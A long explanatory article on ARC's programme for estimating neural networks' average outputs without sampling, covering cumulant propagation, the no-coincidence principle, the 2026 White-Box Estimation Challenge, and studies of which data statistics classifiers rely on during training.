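The right-hand side of the error condition is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs of the network and has to be as accurate as an average over 10,000 samples. The same estimator has to work for every network of a given architecture, and only π can be tailored to the weights.

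To explain why this might be possible, ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is about 0.49, although a crude calculation gives 0.5. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs, and π can include this fact. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. In that case there is no further reason for the 49%, but π only has to identify the bits that matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 settings.

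With time for only 512 settings, the estimator would check those and count the rest as 50/50. Its typical error would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. The principle requires only a match with sampling because such gains are modest. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they contain much more structure, though the principle does not guarantee this.

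### Stopping π from stating the answer

This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the number E[f_θ(x)] for the estimator to copy. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The average is now over x alone, so it depends on c, and π has to be fixed before c is chosen at random. The estimator reads c as well, and the error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[f_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[f_θ(c, x)]],

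where E_c is an average over contexts and E_x an average over x. The limits on time and length stay the same. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 different averages, far too many for π to list, so π has to contain something that helps with most of them.

The condition can't apply to every context. For instance, c might encode a computer program that the network runs on x. The estimator would then have to analyse the hardest possible program without help, since π can't depend on c.

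ARC makes little or no use of π in the problems it has come closest to solving. For networks with random weights, ARC treats the weights as c, so θ is empty and π has nothing to describe. Its estimator for these networks uses cumulant propagation, which calculates statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. For these networks, π would contain tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. In 2025, ARC could calculate an average from these tables by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for a method that would work when the hidden layer was only large.

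### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s), where the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. For every such T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator then receives T(s) and E(s) in place of θ and π, and the error condition averages over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

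Cryptography gives a strong reason to watch the training rather than study only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient algorithm can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. The same could be done to a network, and its explanation would then exist but be practically impossible to find. An algorithm that had followed the training could have recorded the structure as it formed. Wu also weakens the requirement, so that the explanation has to cover only the structure the model relies on to achieve its goals. He presents this as a hope and does not prove it.

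ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that π is true. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can report this, but there may be no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to use the report without verifying it. If π had to be verifiable, ARC would multiply the estimator's time limit by the number of weights. For ResNet-50 that is a factor of about 25 million, which ARC doubts would be feasible in practice.

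### The no-coincidence principle

The programme assumes that surprising behaviour has a reason. Wu takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, and it doesn't apply to ordinary luck. The first 100,000 decimal digits of pi include more odd digits than even ones, but random digits would do so about half the time. The principle does apply when a network's error rate on a formally defined task is so low that even the best of an enormous number of random functions would do much worse.

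Wu presents Neyman's precise version of the principle. It concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit is special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some efficient verifier accepts a reasonably short hint for every special circuit, but accepts no such hint for 99% of random circuits with n layers.

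A special circuit is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If n is 20, then 2^40 inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has a 2^-20 chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should therefore do so, and the probability that none does is about 10^-455,000. There are fewer than 10^3,500 circuits with 20 layers, so we shouldn't expect even one to be special by chance. Someone could still design a special circuit, and the hint would then describe the design. The conjecture remains unproven. Raising the 99% to 100% would make it equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

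The Hadamard conjecture is a difficult case for the principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but researchers at ARC have looked for a simple heuristic argument for it without success.

The presumption of independence even suggests, wrongly, that no 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix exists. Two random rows of 16 signs agree in exactly half of their positions with a probability of about 0.196. If we treat all 120 pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among the 2^256 possible grids is about 2 × 10^-8. But a simple doubling construction produces a Hadamard matrix for every power of two. Nobody knows of a comparable reason why one should exist for every multiple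 of 4. If the no-coincidence principle is right, either the conjecture is false or mathematicians have missed a simple explanation.

### Explanations as compression

ARC's best guess is that π should be a compressed description of the network. It calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can quickly rebuild it. ARC suggests first finding an estimator that needs no advice and works on everything that isn't efficiently compressible. For anything else, π would be the compressed version, and the estimator would check that π rebuilds the original and then analyse π instead. This assumes that any structure that could make the estimator inaccurate also makes a shorter description possible.

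Length alone is a poor measure of structure, though. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and it is highest for random strings, which have no structure to explain. ARC therefore also draws on sophistication, which leaves out the random part and is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For a network, π would describe a distribution from which the trained weights could be a typical draw. An estimator that works well on typical draws could then handle weights that would look highly unusual in a random network.

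AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, shows another difficulty. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to rebuild its weights, so the weights have a very short description. But rebuilding them means repeating the whole training run. ARC tentatively proposes a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

An explanation can also be longer than the rules it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that fit in about 200 bits, but a correlation between cells might depend on a moving pattern that takes 250 cells to describe. ARC replies that such a pattern matters only if it often arises from random starting positions, in which case a search that used as much computing power as the simulation should also find it.

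These ideas are largely untested. The overview of ARC's research says that many of them are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### What π would hold for a composed network

ARC doesn't list what π would contain for a composed network, but we can infer that π needs to describe the structure of the generator, the structure of the classifier, and the dependence between the two.

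Suppose a generator draws a tiger in 10% of its pictures, and only tigers are orange or striped. The classifier has one unit that responds to orange fur and another that responds to stripes, and it outputs "tiger" when both are active. Each unit is active on 10% of the pictures. An estimator given only these rates would multiply them and predict that the classifier labels 1% of pictures "tiger", but the correct figure is 10%.

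To correct this, π has to include three facts: the same random numbers in z control both the colour and the stripes, the classifier requires both, and the generator's stripes activate the classifier's stripe unit. The last fact needs checking because generated images often differ from photographs in fine texture. If the unit responded to only half of the generated tigers, the correct figure would be 5%.

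For a text-to-image generator, the context c could be the prompt and x the noise. If the only prompts were the names of 200 classes, π could get around the principle by listing 200 averages. With free-form prompts there would be far too many averages to list, so π would have to describe how the features specified in a prompt affect the classifier.

The "train and explain" version becomes harder to apply. Generators and classifiers are usually trained separately, so neither training run shows how one network responds to the other's features. The explaining algorithm would have to follow both runs and then work out the connection. People who download a trained generator rarely have a record of its training, so they would have to find its structure from the final weights alone.

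## Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC's main algorithm for estimating a network's average output from its weights is cumulant propagation. It starts from a statistical summary of the inputs and computes the same kind of summary for each layer in turn. The last summary includes the average output, so the algorithm doesn't need to run the network on any examples.

The basic idea is older than ARC. In 1999 Frey and Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output when its input is Gaussian, and in 2024 Wright and colleagues derived formulas for covariances. Christiano, Neyman and Xu described the version with cumulants in 2022, for circuits of additions and multiplications. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends covariance propagation in neural networks to cumulants of any order. Wu calls methods of this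 kind deduction-projection estimators, because they deduce how each layer changes a distribution and then project the result onto a family of distributions simple enough to store.

### What the summary contains

The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures dependence among three variables that their means and covariances don't account for. If the variables have mean 0, it is the average of their product, E[x1 x2 x3]. The same variable can appear more than once, so E[x1² x2] is also a third-order cumulant. From the fourth order on, the formula subtracts the part of the average that comes from lower-order cumulants.

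All cumulants of order three and above are 0 for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from Gaussian. A layer of 256 units has 32,896 variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and about 183 million fourth-order cumulants. These are far too many to keep them all, so the algorithm keeps only those up to some maximum order K.

### The steps

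*Estimating the expected output* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function, such as the ReLU, to every number separately. Cumulant propagation goes through such a network as follows:

1. Start from the cumulants of the input. For independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
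2. At each matrix multiplication, transform the cumulants exactly. If y_i is the sum of W_ij x_j over all j, its mean is the same weighted sum of the means. The covariance of y_i and y_j is the sum of W_ik W_jl Cov(x_k, x_l) over all k and l. Third-order cumulants use three weights in each term, and so on.
3. At each activation function, approximate the cumulants of the results and keep those up to order K.
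4. After the last layer, return the means.

All the approximation happens in the third step, which replaces the activation function with a sum of polynomials called a Hermite expansion. For a ReLU whose input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The polynomials 1, z and z² − 1 are the first three Hermite polynomials. They are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian, so each term accounts for a separate part of the output. The linear term explains 73% of the variance of ReLU(z), and the quadratic term raises this to 97%. Units have different means and variances, so the algorithm makes a separate expansion for each.

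With these polynomials it can calculate how two ReLUs vary together. If their inputs are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have covariance c, then

Cov(ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2)) = 0.25c + 0.080c² + smaller terms.

When c is 0.1, the first term gives 0.0250 and the true value is 0.0258. Two different units in a wide network with random weights typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, where n is the width, so using only the first term causes little error. The error is larger for a unit's variance, where c is 1. The first term then gives 0.25, while the true value is 0.341.

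The algorithm therefore separately treats cumulants in which a unit appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When K is odd, it also keeps one extra number that summarises the next-order cumulants. Without these two adjustments, the error in the paper's experiments stopped falling as the networks became wider, and the algorithm no longer matched sampling.

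### Means only, or means and covariances

With K = 1, the method is called mean propagation. It keeps the mean of every unit and a single average variance for the whole layer. To find the variance of a weighted sum, it multiplies this average variance by the sum of the squared weights, as if the units were unrelated. It then treats the sum as Gaussian and calculates the mean of its ReLU exactly.

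Covariance propagation, the case K = 2, keeps the whole covariance matrix. The mean and variance of each ReLU still come from exact formulas for a Gaussian input. For two different units, the method multiplies the covariance of their inputs by each unit's probability of being active. If both inputs have mean 0, each unit is active half of the time, so the covariance falls to a quarter of its value before the ReLU.

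A network with one unit, ReLU(x1 + x2), is enough to show the difference. Let x1 and x2 be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ, so the network's average output depends only on the variance of x1 + x2.

| Inputs | Variance of x1 + x2 | True average | Estimate with K = 1 | Estimate with K = 2 |
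|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| x1 = x2 = z | 4 | 0.798 | 0.564 | 0.798 |
| x1 = z, x2 = −z | 0 | 0 | 0.564 | 0 |

Mean propagation gives the same answer in every row because the means and variances are the same. Covariance propagation gets all three right.

### Dependence that covariance misses

Suppose a small generator takes one Gaussian number z and produces x1 = z and x2 = (z² − 1)/√2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is E[z³ − z]/√2, which is 0 because odd powers of z average to 0. x1 and x2 therefore have the same means, variances and covariance as two independent noise inputs, although x1 determines x2.

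If a network computes x1² x2, its average output is E[x1²]E[x2] = 0 on independent inputs and E[z⁴ − z²]/√2 = (3 − 1)/√2 = √2 on the generator's inputs. Covariance propagation that starts from x1 and x2 must return the same estimate for both, because the two input distributions have the same mean and covariance.

Starting from z instead recovers the missing information. The generator becomes the first layer. Its output x1 is the first Hermite polynomial in z, and x2 is the second divided by √2. To find the third-order cumulant of x1, x1 and x2, the algorithm pairs each of the two copies of x1 with one of the two factors of z in x2. There are two ways to do this, and each contributes 1 because z has variance 1. Dividing their sum by the √2 in x2 gives 2/√2 = √2, the correct value.

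This works only if K is at least 3. With K = 2, the algorithm would calculate a covariance of 0 at the end of the generator and pass nothing else to the classifier, so it would lose the dependence that the generator makes available.

Higher orders don't always help, either. For the same two inputs, the true average of ReLU(x1 + x2) is 0.499, and covariance propagation gives 0.564. The first correction changes nothing, because it multiplies the third-order cumulant of the sum by a coefficient that is 0 for a ReLU whose input has mean 0. The fourth-order correction lowers the estimate by 0.211 to 0.353, which is further from the truth. The sixth-order correction is larger still, at 0.564. The expansion works well for distributions close to Gaussian, but this sum is far from Gaussian. Calculating the average directly over z avoids the problem, but that is easy only because z is a single number.

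Dependence can also be of much higher order. For example, a generator could produce ten independent bits, written as +1 or −1, and an eleventh equal to their product. Any ten of these eleven bits are independent, so every cumulant that mixes different bits is 0 up to order ten. A classifier that multiplies all eleven always outputs 1, but cumulant propagation with K = 10 estimates 0.

### How well it works on random networks

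The main results in *Estimating the expected output* concern networks where departures from a Gaussian should be small. Every layer has n units, the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian noise. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output over inputs. The researchers then average the squared error over many random choices of weights.

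For a fixed number of layers, the best version provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², which is n times longer. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a target ε² no larger than about 1/n². Smaller targets require a larger K. The basic algorithm only matches sampling, which is what ARC's matching sampling principle requires. The best version gains the extra factor of n by storing cumulants of order three and above more compactly.

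The experiments compared the methods' error and number of arithmetic operations, with K from 1 to 4, on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The true averages came from running about 17 billion samples through each network. At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

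These gains are measured in arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. Matrix multiplications account for nearly all the operations, but the small calculations between them take most of the running time.

Depth is the more basic problem because each layer adds some error, whereas error doesn't build up this way with sampling. The researchers conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. Their measurements roughly agree.

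Covariance propagation through a network of width n with L layers takes about as much compute as n samples. If we ignore constants, its error matches that of (n/L)² samples, so it is about n/L² times as efficient as sampling. At width 256, this ratio is 64 with 2 layers, 16 with 4 and 4 with 8. With 32 layers it is 1/4, so sampling is more efficient. The ignored constants could easily change the depth at which sampling becomes more efficient.

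### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer, using a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The programs may use sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid it, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

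The first prize round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Its best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second round, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. By the rough formula above, this raises the gain of covariance propagation from 1/4 to 4. The budget in both rounds allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

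The official results of Phase 1 were still pending when Phase 2 opened, but many entrants had published their methods. jamesrahenry (2026) collected these reports in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* with the help of a language model. He also competed, and the numbers come from the entrants. AIcrowd scores each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the fraction of the budget it used, with a minimum fraction of one half. Lower scores are better.

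| Method in Phase 1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Propagation with compressed fourth-order cumulants | 1.65 × 10^-6 |
| Ordinary sampling | about 6.5 × 10^-7 |
| Evenly spread sample inputs, corrected with propagated statistics | 9.1 × 10^-8 |
| Gaussian approximation given the exact means and covariances at every layer | 5.5 × 10^-8 |

The first and third entries are by Team Puffi. The team's propagation method keeps only a few combinations of the fourth-order cumulants and recalculates the rest at each layer. On 30 new networks, its error was 77% lower than that of the paper's K = 3 algorithm and 48% lower than that of K = 4, and it used about 1/200 of the computation of K = 4. The method improves on ARC's own method for deep networks, but its error was still about eight times that of the best sampling design on the same networks.

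Much of the samplers' advantage came from choosing inputs well. Several entrants used a Kerdock design, a set of about 66,000 directions spread very evenly over a sphere. Team Puffi found that independent random inputs gave 2.36 times as much error. Its best entry then corrected the sampled estimate by propagating statistics through the first nine layers, comparing them with the sampled values there, and adjusting the final averages accordingly. This reduced the error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%).

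The last row of the table is a test that nobody could enter in the contest. Another entrant, trim_qewas, replaced the means and covariances inside an estimator with their true values to see how much it could improve. The result beats both of Team Puffi's entries. This suggests that most of the error in deep networks comes from small errors in the means and covariances that grow from layer to layer, and that much less comes from the Gaussian approximation at the last step.

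Some of this error is surprisingly regular. jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that two teams found by trial that multiplying the propagated estimates by about 0.992 cut the score to roughly a third. Nobody has explained the constant. He also compared sampling with the formulas on networks of different shapes. Sampling overtook the formulas at about 24 layers for width 64, and only beyond 48 layers for width 1,024. At 256 by 32, the shape used in Phase 1, the two were almost equal in his test, so the winning samplers led because of refinements like the Kerdock design.

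Entrants have combined the two approaches in Phase 2 as well. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) averages an estimate from covariance propagation, weighted 0.75, with one from sampling, weighted 0.25. It reports a score 24.85% below its baseline on 100 public networks while using 9.3% of the budget. If the two errors are uncorrelated and sampling's mean squared error is three times that of propagation, these weights are the best possible and give a mean squared error exactly 25% below that of propagation alone.

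All the networks in the contest have random weights and receive Gaussian noise. The contest therefore tests how errors build up with depth, and its results provide little direct evidence about behaviour on photographs or in trained classifiers.

### Starting from structured inputs

One could apply the same algorithm to photographs by starting from their measured cumulants. The number of cumulants is one obstacle. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image give about 308,000 variances and covariances, 81 million third-order cumulants and 16 billion fourth-order ones.

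The shortcut for covariances also becomes less accurate, because it relies on different units being almost uncorrelated and neighbouring pixels are often strongly correlated. For two Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the first term of the expansion gives a covariance of 0.225 after the ReLU, but the true value is 0.296. Kuang and Lin (2026) use exact formulas for these covariances, which make little difference in wide random networks but should matter more for strongly correlated inputs.

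Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) applied a very similar method to real data in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they measured the cumulants of each class separately and used them to train small networks in settings such as MNIST. They trained on the gradient of an estimated loss instead of a loss measured on individual images. Their implementation and error analysis focused on K = 2, which treats the activations for each class as Gaussian.

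Handling each class separately can capture a good deal of higher-order structure with little extra computation. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in every image of one and 0.1 in every image of the other. Then ReLU(x − 0.5) averages 0.2. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.16, because it puts most of its probability near 0.5, where there are no images. Handling each class separately and averaging the results gives exactly 0.2. Real classes also vary internally in ways that no Gaussian describes, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, and one could divide such classes further.

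A generator removes the need to measure any cumulants, because its input z is Gaussian noise, whose cumulants are known. But the algorithm then has to preserve the structure through the generator's layers, and it discards everything above order K at each layer, including the one where the picture enters the classifier. At that layer, the distribution is as complicated as the distribution of photographs, and there are at least as many cumulants to choose from.

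The generator's depth also matters. A diffusion model might add 1,500 layers, which is more than the width of any network in ARC's contest. With depth L and width n, L/n would then be greater than 1, so if the conjectured error bound of (L/n)^K held, raising K would increase the bound.

Diffusion models also reuse their weights. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) studies a related case, in which a random network forecasts how a system will change by repeatedly taking its own output as its next input. Tracking only the mean and covariance became unstable over long forecasts, with covariances that grew without limit, and a single Gaussian could not represent the shapes of the distributions that developed. The paper proposes tracking many local Gaussians and periodically redrawing them at random, and one example used 100 Gaussians, redrawn every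 10 steps. A similar method might help with diffusion models, though it brings some sampling back into the estimate.

### Trained weights and advice

Random weights keep a network close to Gaussian by mixing many unrelated features. If 100 independent features each have variance 1 and a third-order cumulant of 2, a unit that adds them with randomly signed weights of ±0.1 also has variance 1, but its third-order cumulant is typically only about 0.02. Training might instead produce a unit that responds to just one of the features, and its third-order cumulant would still be 2, a hundred times larger.

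Stopping the algorithm at a low order is therefore harder to justify for trained networks. ARC expects that specific higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important in them, but gives no measurements of how much they grow. One experiment in the 2026 paper may reflect this difficulty. The researchers trained a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network by following the gradient of a propagated estimate. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. The researchers suggest this may be because their guarantees no longer apply once the weights start to change.

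Some evidence suggests that related methods can work on trained networks if the networks are small enough. Wu used a deduction-projection estimator to train a small recurrent network on a toy algorithmic task with a formally defined input distribution. Accuracy measured on samples doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so its gradient can't be used for training. The estimated accuracy does have a useful gradient, and training on it often worked better than training on cross-entropy loss, the usual substitute.

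For larger networks, ARC proposes giving the estimator advice, the input π, that specifies which higher-order cumulants to track so that it can ignore the rest. In the example with x1 = z and x2 = (z² − 1)/√2, the advice would only need to include the third-order cumulant of x1, x1 and x2. Covariance propagation with that one extra number would then give the correct average of x1² x2. A layer of 256 units has about 9.5 billion fifth-order cumulants, so an otherwise impossible calculation would take little compute if the estimator tracked only a few thousand well-chosen ones.

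ARC hopes to build up the advice during training. The network starts out random, so it needs no advice at first. After each small change to the weights, an algorithm would update the list of cumulants worth tracking. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It has largely solved the base case for wide, shallow networks, but it doesn't yet have an algorithm for the update and expects finding one to be much harder.

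ARC also suggests that the advice could be a distribution from which the trained weights could be a typical draw, but it doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, to its own weights. The later layers would depend on the output, and a compact description of the original weights might not reveal any structure in that output. The advice would have to describe the output instead.

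## Which regularities of the data a network responds to

Photographs have far more cumulants than any estimator can store, so predicting a classifier's average output requires knowing which ones matter. Researchers have studied this by building copies of a dataset that share some of its statistics, such as the average brightness of each pixel, but are otherwise simpler or more random.

If a network has the same accuracy on the copy as on the real data, the shared statistics are enough to predict that accuracy. If the accuracies differ, the network also responds to something the copy lacks. Most of these experiments match the statistics of each class separately, because statistics pooled over all classes contain much less information about what distinguishes a cat from a truck. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can make the same number of mistakes on two sets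 of images for different reasons.

### Why the lowest orders could be enough

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give an argument based on the loss L(x), the quantity that training reduces. It is small when the network gives the correct label of x a high probability. If x is a single number with mean μ, expanding L around μ and averaging gives

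E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L''(μ) E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L'''(μ) E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

The averages on the right are the central moments of the data. Together with the mean, they contain the same information as the cumulants up to the same order. With many inputs, the formula has a term for every combination of inputs.

The term of order k is divided by k!, so the low-order terms dominate as long as L curves gently. For example, suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If L(x) = e^x, the terms up to second order sum to 1.5, close to the true average of 1.543. If L(x) = e^(3x), which curves more sharply, they sum to 5.5, well below the true average of 10.07.

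Belrose and colleagues expect a network with random starting weights to resemble the gentle curve. Training then fits the derivatives of L to the data, which can make the higher-order terms large, probably in roughly increasing order. They offer this as motivation, not proof. The formula also requires a smooth function. A ReLU network is not smooth, but a smooth network can approximate it as closely as we like.

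Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, had already conjectured that classifiers use statistics of higher and higher order as training progresses, which they called the distributional simplicity bias. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had earlier reported that networks begin by learning an essentially linear classifier. That result is about the function a network computes, while the 2022 conjecture is about which features of the data influence it.

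### One unit, three stages

A single unit shows the difference between the two ideas. Refinetti and colleagues trained one on two classes of points, each spread evenly over its own rectangle, with many extra inputs of pure Gaussian noise. The unit can only separate the classes with a flat boundary, so its function never becomes more complex. Training can only turn the boundary, and it does so in three stages:

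1. The weights first line up with the difference between the two class means.
2. They then move towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance within the classes.
3. Finally, the fourth-order cumulants of each class turn the boundary towards the one that separates the rectangles perfectly.

Suppose the class means differ by 2 in each of two independent Gaussian inputs, with variances 4 and 1. If the unit uses only the means, it weights both inputs equally and is right 81% of the time. Fisher's discriminant, which also uses the covariance, gives the noisier input a quarter of the other's weight and is right 87% of the time.

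Refinetti and colleagues confirmed the stages by also training the same unit on Gaussian clouds that matched some of the rectangles' statistics. The unit stopped at the first stage when the clouds matched only the means, and at the second when they also matched the covariances. It reached zero error when trained on the rectangles themselves. All three versions of the unit had the same error on the rectangles at the start of training, so the covariances and higher-order statistics did not yet matter.

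### Copies of CIFAR-10

The same study built three main copies of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier) on each, using the same starting weights. It tested every network on real images.

| Training images | What they share with CIFAR-10 | How long accuracy matches that of training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from ten Gaussians, one per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 steps |
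| Samples from ten GANs, one per class | Mean and covariance, and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 steps |
| cifar5m, samples from a diffusion model that another classifier labelled | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 steps |

Each step used 128 images, so fifty steps cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set. The whole training run went through the set 200 times. Means and covariances therefore describe the data well enough for only a very short part of training.

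The experiment can't show whether the third order becomes important before the fourth. Either all of a distribution's cumulants above the second order are zero, as in a Gaussian, or infinitely many are nonzero. Refinetti and colleagues therefore couldn't build a copy of the data that adds one order at a time, and used generators instead.

They found the same sequence in a two-layer network, in two other convolutional networks and in a transformer. Random starting weights might cause this sequence, since they keep a network close to Gaussian. To test this, they repeated the experiment on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights are large and strongly correlated. It learned faster and ended up more accurate, but still diverged from the copies in the same order.

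Surprisingly, the two-layer network in the long run classified real images better after training on the Gaussian samples than after training on the GAN images, which look far more realistic. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that exact means and covariances help such a simple network more than approximate higher-order structure does. Even LeNet, an early convolutional network, did better with the GAN images. A generator that is good enough for explaining one classifier may therefore be a poor choice for another.

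The GAN images and the diffusion images presumably have different higher-order cumulants. If a network responded to all of the third-order cumulants, its accuracies after training on these two copies should diverge from each other as soon as they diverge from its accuracy after training on the Gaussian copy. Instead, the accuracies for the GAN and diffusion copies stayed close for much longer. Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of each set of cumulants matters at that stage, perhaps a part that a few patterns can summarise. That would help ARC's plan to track a small selection of cumulants, although nobody has identified the relevant ones in these networks.

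They also checked whether a finer description of the data could replace a higher-order one. They merged the ten classes into two, roughly animals and vehicles, and trained LeNet on either two Gaussians or ten. Both versions stopped matching real data at the same point, so dividing the classes further didn't delay the need for higher orders. Ten Gaussians did give better accuracy at the end of training.

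### Editing the test images

A finished classifier has already learned from real data, so it is more natural to change the test images than its training. Belrose and colleagues "grafted" the low-order statistics of one class onto images of another, and they also "deleted" everything except the low-order statistics.

For a single pixel with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A in class A, and μ_B and σ_B in class B, grafting uses the formula

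T(x) = μ_B + (σ_B/σ_A)(x − μ_A).

For whole images, a matrix replaces σ_B/σ_A, so that the edited images also have the covariances of class B. When both classes are Gaussian, the formula (known as Gaussian optimal transport) changes the images less than any other method of matching these statistics. An edited photograph of a truck can still look like a truck to a person, although its colours and contrast have shifted.

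The researchers then counted how often the network assigned an edited image to the class whose statistics the image had received. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and a good classifier that ignored the edit would score almost 0%. Every network they tested scored well above 10% at some point during training. ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, exceeded 40% after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps.

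The deletion test used generated images that had the correct means, or the correct means and covariances, but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on images that matched only the means peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified images with independent pixels more accurately than real ones.

Both effects faded later in training, and by the end, accuracy on the altered images had often fallen below chance. The trained networks therefore need more than means and covariances to recognise a class. They may still use covariances along with other structure, since failing on images with little other structure doesn't show that they ignore covariances.

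The results depended heavily on the dataset but little on the size of the network. Accuracy barely fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Samples that match only the means and covariances of MNIST are clearly recognisable as digits, whereas the equivalent samples for CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes. A Gaussian description that works on MNIST may therefore fail on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10.

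### The same test on text

Belrose and colleagues prove that means and covariances are meaningful for text. They assign each position in a text one number per token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the token that occurs there and 0 for all others. If we multiply the number for "the" in position 1 by the number for "cat" in position 2, the average of this product over all texts is the probability that a text begins with "the cat". In general, the moments of order k are the frequencies of combinations of up to k tokens, which are called n-grams when the tokens are adjacent.

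One can easily make text that matches the data's frequencies of adjacent token pairs by drawing each token according to how often it follows the previous one in the data. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia language models on such texts. These models have 14 million to 12 billion weights, and their developers saved versions from many points in training.

As the image results would suggest, the loss on texts that matched only single-token or pair frequencies reached a low point after 64 to 256 steps and then rose until about step 1,024. It then fell again. Late in training, the largest model's loss decreased from the beginning of a text to its end, which suggests that the model was working out the unusual statistics from the text it had already read, an ability called in-context learning.

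A language model can predict simple text well both early and late in training, apparently for different reasons. The loss alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, which required a measurement at each position in the text.

### A hidden manifold

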